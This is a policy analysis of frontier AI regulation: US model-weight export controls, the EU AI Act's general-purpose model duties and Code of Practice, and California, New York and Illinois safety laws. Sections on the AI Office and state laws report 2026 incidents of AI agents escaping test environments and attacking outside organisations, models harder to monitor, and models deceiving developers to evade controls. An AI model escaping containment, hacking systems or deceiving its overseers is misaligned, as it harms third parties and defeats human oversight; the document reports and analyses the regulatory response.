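The chip controls divided countries into three groups. Companies headquartered and located in the 19 favoured places could generally buy advanced chips without a licence. Licence applications for exports to arms-embargoed countries and Macau still faced a presumption of denial. All other countries were in a middle group, which included India, Switzerland and Mexico (Crouse 2025, *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains*). Each middle-group country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and could double it through an agreement with the US government. Each customer could order up to about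 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. A company that passed a security review could become a "validated end user" with a separate allowance in each approved country, starting at about 40,000 H100s and reaching about 320,000 in 2027. BIS based this allowance on clusters about a year behind those needed for the most advanced models. Validated companies from the favoured places could build more widely, but could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. American companies with this status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

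### One model, three countries

Suppose the rule is fully in force in February 2026, and an American company wants to place a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations on servers in Japan, India and China. Suppose also that no published model is good enough to have moved the threshold that far. The result depends on who will hold the weights:

| Servers in | American company's own data centre | Local company's data centre |
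|---|---|---|
| Japan | No licence, if security conditions are met | No licence, if security conditions are met |
| India | No licence, if security conditions are met | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| China | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

In Japan, the company needs a compliant building and an assessor's certificate, but it does not have to apply to BIS. The same rules apply to its own data centre in India because the parent company is American. However, the exception for chips does not cover India, so the company must either stay within India's chip quota or become a validated end user. If it wants an Indian partner to run the model instead, it will probably have to keep the weights itself and give the partner access over the internet.

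The regulation did not make clear whether the presumption of denial applied when an American company exported model weights to its own servers in China. The company needed a licence because no exception applied, but the text tied the presumption to the location of the recipient's headquarters, in this case the United States. The Bureau's introduction to the regulation filled this gap by applying the presumption to all destinations outside the favoured list.

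The company could avoid all of these restrictions by publishing the weights. The Indian partner and anyone in China could then download them.

### The case for the rule and the case against it

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the control mainly by the risk of theft and diversion. Every copy abroad gave thieves another target, even in an allied country with good export controls. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and weights are far easier to move than chips. A malicious user who had the weights could also remove a model's safeguards more easily. A leak to a terrorist group could permanently give it the model's full abilities.

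BIS was also worried about where American companies would build large computing clusters. It accepted that they might need some abroad, and might need to store models there to serve foreign customers well. But it wanted the most advanced weights to leave the country only under strict security, and the largest clusters to stay in low-risk places. Slower distribution would give governments time to understand each generation of models before its weights spread widely. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the control as a way to keep closed weights from "non-trusted actors" without hindering open publication.

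A licence requirement does little to prevent theft. Any protection the rule offered against it came from limiting how many places held a copy of the weights and from setting security conditions there. These measures would probably have made theft harder abroad, but a spy could still have tried to steal the original weights in California.

Industry and US partners and allies protested the rule's impact, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The country list helps explain the protests, since it included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left NATO allies such as Poland and Portugal facing chip quotas.

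According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the Trump administration's BIS said in May that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with regulatory requirements and undermined diplomatic relations. Under Biden, BIS had expected only about 800 extra submissions, each taking half an hour for an ordinary application or an hour and a half for a licence exception. That estimate covered only the forms, not the cost of rebuilding a data centre to the new standard, vetting its staff and paying an assessor every year.

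The quotas could also have pushed buyers towards Chinese suppliers once a middle-group country had used up its allowance. Companies seeking validated end user status had to choose between suppliers, because they had to show that they did not depend on advanced chips from companies based in China. The amount of business that moved would have depended on how many competitive chips Chinese makers could supply.

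The objections about allies and Chinese suppliers apply mostly to the chip quotas. The control on weights let American developers use their own data centres in most of the world and sell access to foreign customers. It would have mattered most to developers that wanted to transfer a closed model's weights to a company in the middle group, and to foreign developers that objected to asking the US government for permission to export their own work.

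### A rule that nobody enforced

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the whole rule, including the control on weights. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS, told his staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS promised a formal notice and later a replacement rule, but did not say when the replacement would come or what it would contain, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

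Some news reports described the rule as already rescinded. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) implied the same in its title, but stated more precisely in its text that the department had "initiated" a rescission. The rule's amendments had been part of the regulations since January, and a press release could not remove them. The Diffusion Rule's requirement to attach a purchase order to an application for advanced chips was still in the printed regulations in August 2026.

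Some of the rule's provisions had codified or reinforced earlier BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear after May 2025 whether those were still valid. Until BIS formally deleted 4E091 in November 2026, a developer that sent the weights of a closed model above the threshold to an Indian company without a licence was violating the published regulation. Its only protection was Kessler's instruction, which he or a successor could have withdrawn without making a new rule. In June 2026, with 4E091 still unenforced, the government instead used export law against named models.

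## The European Union's duties for general-purpose models, from August 2025

The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, less than three months after the US government announced that it would not enforce its control on model weights. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. They come from the EU's AI Act, which is a regulation and so binds companies directly in every member state. According to its text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based or trains the model.

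### Two levels of duty

The lower level covers all general-purpose models. The Act defines these by the range of tasks they can perform and sets no numerical threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, as summarised in Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model with 7 billion parameters reaches that figure after about 2.4 trillion training tokens, so the lower level includes many models that are far from the frontier.

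The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the duties at this level. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining
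- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template

Providers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on its architecture and use, are exempt from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from giving documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They lose the exemption if the model is classed as posing systemic risk.

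The upper level covers models with "systemic risk", which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a model falls in this level if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities, though the usefulness of this threshold is now disputed.

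Article 55, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, sets out the additional duties. A provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and ensure "an adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. EU law protects weights through this cybersecurity duty, although Article 55 does not mention them.

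### What a developer does, step by step

Suppose a company decides on 1 March 2027 to train a model with 300 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training would take about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The company knows on 1 March that it will meet the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training won't start until the summer.

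The company may attach an argument that its model, despite its size, poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". A model that was trained inefficiently on a great deal of compute and performs poorly on benchmarks might qualify. The Act allows this only "exceptionally", and the company must prove its case. If the argument fails, the model stays at the upper level.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of business users in the EU. The Commission could use them to designate a mixture-of-experts model that had strong abilities but was trained with only 6 × 10^24 operations. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but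 only with new and detailed reasons. Article 52 provides this route for designated models and does not mention models covered by the compute presumption. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models.

After notification, the company must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and secure the weights. It does not need the Commission's permission to train or release the model, and the Act sets no minimum test score. If a serious incident occurs, the company must document it, report it and propose corrective measures.

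### Companies that modify another developer's model

As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Thousands of companies fine-tune models they did not create. If each became a provider, a small firm that adapted a large model for customer service would have to run its own tests for biological weapons risks.

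For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than almost any customer would use. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. The new provider has to document only its own changes at the lower threshold, but at the higher one it takes on the systemic-risk duties and has to notify the Commission.

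This compute threshold spares nearly all downstream firms, and the Commission expected few modifications to meet it at first. But compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Someone can remove an open model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, and would not become a provider by doing so.

### The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't say how much security is adequate or how many days a company may take before a delay is undue. To address these gaps, the Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how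 the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. US states have since borrowed from it in their own laws.

The chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), begins with a document called a safety and security framework. In it, a company describes how it will identify risks, which levels of risk it will accept, and what it will do when a model approaches them. The framework is due within four weeks of the notice to the Commission, so the company in the example would have to finish it by 12 April. All signatories must examine four risks:

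- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The company itself decides how much risk is acceptable. It must define measurable levels of risk, preferably in terms of what the model can do, and leave a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards, or delay or withdraw the model.

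The second main document is the model report, which applies the framework to one model. It describes the evaluations and safeguards and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that signatories must submit the report to the AI Office before they place the model on the market. The Code lets a company acting in good faith send the full version up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report on time. The AI Office can read the report and ask questions, but the company doesn't have to wait for its approval to release the model. A company generally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

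#### Outside evaluation

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless they can show that their model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. They can also go ahead without independent evaluators if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but they must then take the added uncertainty into account.

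The second exception is reasonable while there are few good evaluators, but a company could set conditions so demanding that nobody meets them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office has held on what qualifications and independence evaluators should have. A shared standard would make it harder for a company to reject every candidate or to hire a friendly one.

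#### Protecting the weights

Each signatory to the Code sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. The list must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any "other expected threat actors". The company decides, at least at first, whether a foreign intelligence service belongs in the last group. ALLAI lists measures that include blocking unauthorised network access, protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders. The Code is less specific than the American Diffusion Rule, which set requirements for details such as the audit standard and the windows. But that rule applied to data centres holding weights abroad under a licence exception, while the Code covers the developer's own servers at home.

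The Code waives these security measures for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The Diffusion Rule's exclusion compared training operations, so it could exempt a stronger model that an efficient developer had trained with fewer operations. The Code's waiver can't do this because it compares capability, though people can disagree about which of two models is more capable. The security measures also end when a company publishes the weights.

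#### Incident deadlines

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
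| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report can be brief. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies must keep incident records for at least five years and their wider safety records for at least ten.

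### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

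A company that refuses to sign the code of practice has the same duties but must prove its compliance differently. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance, which the Commission assesses. Meta therefore has more freedom than OpenAI to design its own procedures, but less certainty that the AI Office will accept them. The same is true of xAI for copyright and documentation.

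### Powers and fines since 2 August 2026

The duties were binding from the start, but during the first year the European Commission couldn't fine providers for ignoring them. It used technical compliance dialogues, in which providers explain their practices and the AI Office suggests improvements. The Commission describes these dialogues in a question-and-answer page as its "first tool of choice" and says they will continue.

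Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) lists the formal powers that the AI Office now has in addition to the dialogues. The office can demand information and documents, access a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct a breach or reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider could withdraw a closed-weight model simply by cutting off European customers, but with an open-weight model it could do little more than take down its own download page.

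Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million, while €15 million is the maximum for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under the Act, it can also fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

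The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) refers to special rules in Article 111(3) for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. These rules give providers until 2 August 2027 to comply. They cover Llama 3.1 405B, which was released in July 2024. The extra time will probably matter little for closed models, since developers replace them quickly and may retire most of the old ones before the deadline.

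### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It came into force on 27 July 2026, a week before the enforcement powers took effect. Most news coverage was about its delay to the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

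The amendments did not change the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's pages on Articles 52 and 53 show the law as amended on 27 July and mark no changes in either article. The two-week notice, the right to contest the presumption, the documentation and copyright duties and the limited open-source exemption all remain. The 10^25 presumption, the duties in Article 55, the fines and the 2027 deadline for older models also remain. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, states that they rolled back nothing already in force. While the amendments were still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also noted that the delay did not directly affect the Office's enforcement powers over models.

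For frontier developers, the most important change is that the AI Office now supervises AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office replaces national authorities in this role, with some exceptions, so a developer like OpenAI deals mainly with one regulator for both its models and the systems based on them. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* includes the lawmakers' reasons for giving the Office new enforcement powers. The same law postponed the high-risk duties, which are some of the rules the Office would enforce on these systems.

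The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, effective 2 December 2026. The ban affects model developers that offer image generators, but it does not add to the duties in Articles 51 to 55.

### The AI Office's first four months

The new powers arrived just after OpenAI disclosed, in July 2026, that an AI agent running on two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 31 July, Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

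The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Drawing on his work representing model providers, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected companies to have already checked whether their models counted as general-purpose or systemic-risk, drafted their documents and appointed a representative in the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it can learn what companies leave out of their answers.

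On 11 September the Commission raised the possibility of stronger measures. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that providers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies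 ran models in environments the models couldn't break out of.

The scientific panel, a body of 60 experts, contributed some of the questions put to the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked the companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

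On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026, requests for information were the only publicly known enforcement steps against model providers, with no fines and no orders to change or withdraw a model.

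#### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market, which could prevent an investigation. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think the AI Office therefore has no authority over them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

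The Act's text partly supports each side. The exemption plainly covers testing of unreleased models. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would be odd if nothing that happened in development counted. The exemption also applies only before release, so a company could hardly claim it for tests of a model that it already sold in Europe. Nor does the exemption cover "testing in real world conditions", but lawmakers probably had planned field trials in mind, and the phrase is a poor description of a model reaching the internet by accident.

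A company may run its most capable models internally for months before it sells them. If the exemption were read broadly, the Commission would be notified that such a model exists but would have little power over what the company does with it.

### Objections from industry

Companies mostly complain that the rules are burdensome and vague. Latham & Watkins, a law firm that advises companies on the rules, writes in *EU AI Act* that the Code imposes extensive obligations, and that its guidelines for compliance and audit structures may conflict with how companies already divide responsibility. The firm also finds the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. The Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, and a model's developer often can't see what happens inside a customer's product. A company that learns someone died after talking to its chatbot may have ten days to decide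 whether the model was involved.

Over-reporting should do companies little harm. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice, and the first case offers companies only limited reassurance. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, and five months later OpenAI faced the prospect of a formal investigation. But the hack was already public, so staying silent would have done little to protect the company.

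Kaplan is partly right that the Code exceeds the Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models don't include a two-day deadline, six-monthly updates or a call for outside evaluators. The Commission can answer that the Code is voluntary and that companies had asked what "adequate" meant, but this answer is weakened because the AI Office will probably judge companies that don't sign against the Code anyway. The burden falls on few companies. Those at the upper level spend tens or hundreds of millions on a training run, and most of them have signed.

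### Objections from safety researchers

Safety researchers, by contrast, worry that the system relies too much on companies' own reporting. The developer counts its own compute, sets its own risk limits, runs most of the tests and writes the report. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

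The Commission has the legal power to check a company's report by evaluating the model itself or appointing independent experts, and a false answer can lead to a fine. On 30 July 2026 it announced a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, who researches the verification and control of AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. None of this deters a company much until the AI Office has tested a model and compared the results with the company's report, and the Office has not announced any such evaluation.

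Staffing limits how often it could do so. Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office worked on enforcement. The Commission counted 145 staff in total, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team, and had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if every new post went to those two teams, they would have 110 people. In a report cited by Lawfare, Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

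Touzet suggested that the Office concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and judging by its early requests, it seems to be doing roughly that. She also thought that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. The Commission is making these early decisions under pressure from Washington. After the EU announced in July 2026 that it was fining Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. Both companies that the AI Office is now questioning about break-ins are American.

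## US state laws and the attempts to override them, 2024 to 2026

After President Trump revoked the 2023 reporting duty, no federal statute required American frontier developers to test their models, publish safety plans or report accidents. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on some of these subjects. Congress and the White House have tried since 2025 to block state AI laws, but so far they have not blocked these three.

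### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt was SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which state senator Scott Wiener wrote and the legislature passed in August 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also applied to a company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune such a model and spent over $10 million doing so.

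Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol, protection against theft of the model, and the ability to shut it down completely. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so publishing the weights would not have violated it. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required annual outside audits from 2026 and incident reports within 72 hours.

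The most disputed part was liability. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes it as strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it was. The final text was milder. It required developers to take "reasonable care" and let the attorney general sue over violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for such a violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute the first time and 30 per cent after that.

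OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against it, an unusual step for a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting.

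The objection about size can't have been decisive, because a year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. That law dropped the shutdown duty, the ban on risky releases and the liability for harm.

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Wiener drew on it for a new bill, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

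SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A bank that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model is probably outside the definition, because the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, that much compute. Most of the demanding duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

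#### Published documents

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft by outsiders or its own staff. The law doesn't prescribe any of these practices, so a company could satisfy the section on weights with security far below what the Diffusion Rule demanded of data centres abroad, if it described its practices honestly and kept to them.

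The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

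Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. A small company's report covers little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large company must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. An existing system card, the document that companies commonly publish with a new model, can serve as the report. The state doesn't receive the report in advance, so officials may not see the test results until the model is released.

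#### Internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. The summaries are confidential and are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to Cal OES. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis of the late amendments.

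#### Incidents

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers:

- theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or bodily injury
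- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke it

If a foreign intelligence service copies a company's best model and nobody is hurt, the first item in SB 53 does not require the company to report it, even though the theft can't be reversed and any harm may come much later. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to report such a theft within five days.

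#### Whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 protects employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, and late amendments removed contractors. Critics told the San Francisco Public Press that the protections were weaker than advertised (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower statute, but it protects people who report violations of law, so they have less protection if they report something dangerous but legal.

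The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005 per cent of revenue per violation, whereas the EU's maximum is 3 per cent. The section on fines covers only large developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but faces no fine under SB 53 if it does neither.

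### How New York's RAISE Act came to resemble SB 53

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 took its final form. That version, which was closer to SB 1047, banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

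Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that pressure from the technology industry also played a part. The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law. They also removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

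New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and its framework and release report largely follow California's, including the parts on weights and internal use. The main difference is that developers have 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, as Pozza, Scott and White explain. Registration for large developers has already opened, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

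New York relies on its general labour law to protect whistleblowers. Unlike SB 53, that law covers former employees and individual contractors as well as current staff. Only the attorney general can enforce the RAISE Act, and injured people cannot sue under it, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act borrows many of its core duties from the other two states' laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Unlike those laws, it also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

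Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, and its requirements for a published framework and audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The delay to the framework hardly matters, because any company large enough to need one in Illinois already has to publish one in California. The delay to the audits gives auditors time to prepare. A draft of California's SB 53, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also required annual audits but postponed them until 2030 so that the new AI auditing industry could grow. The legislature then dropped the audit requirement.

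Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* describes the audits as checks on whether laboratories meet their own safety commitments. Such audits will make it harder for a company to publish an impressive framework and ignore it, but a company with weak commitments can still pass. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and effects on open-source work.

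| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
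| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for risk staff | General labour law | Own protections and internal reporting rules |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Separate maximum for repeat violations |

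### A model that leaves its test environment

Suppose a large developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that AI agents have left a test environment and broken into another company's servers. Its reporting duties depend on details it may not know that morning. The table assumes that New York and Illinois interpret their borrowed definitions as California does, and that the developer recognises at once that the incident is reportable.

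| What the company finds | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents used a badly configured network. They deceived nobody and nobody was hurt. | Probably no report | Probably no report | Probably no report |
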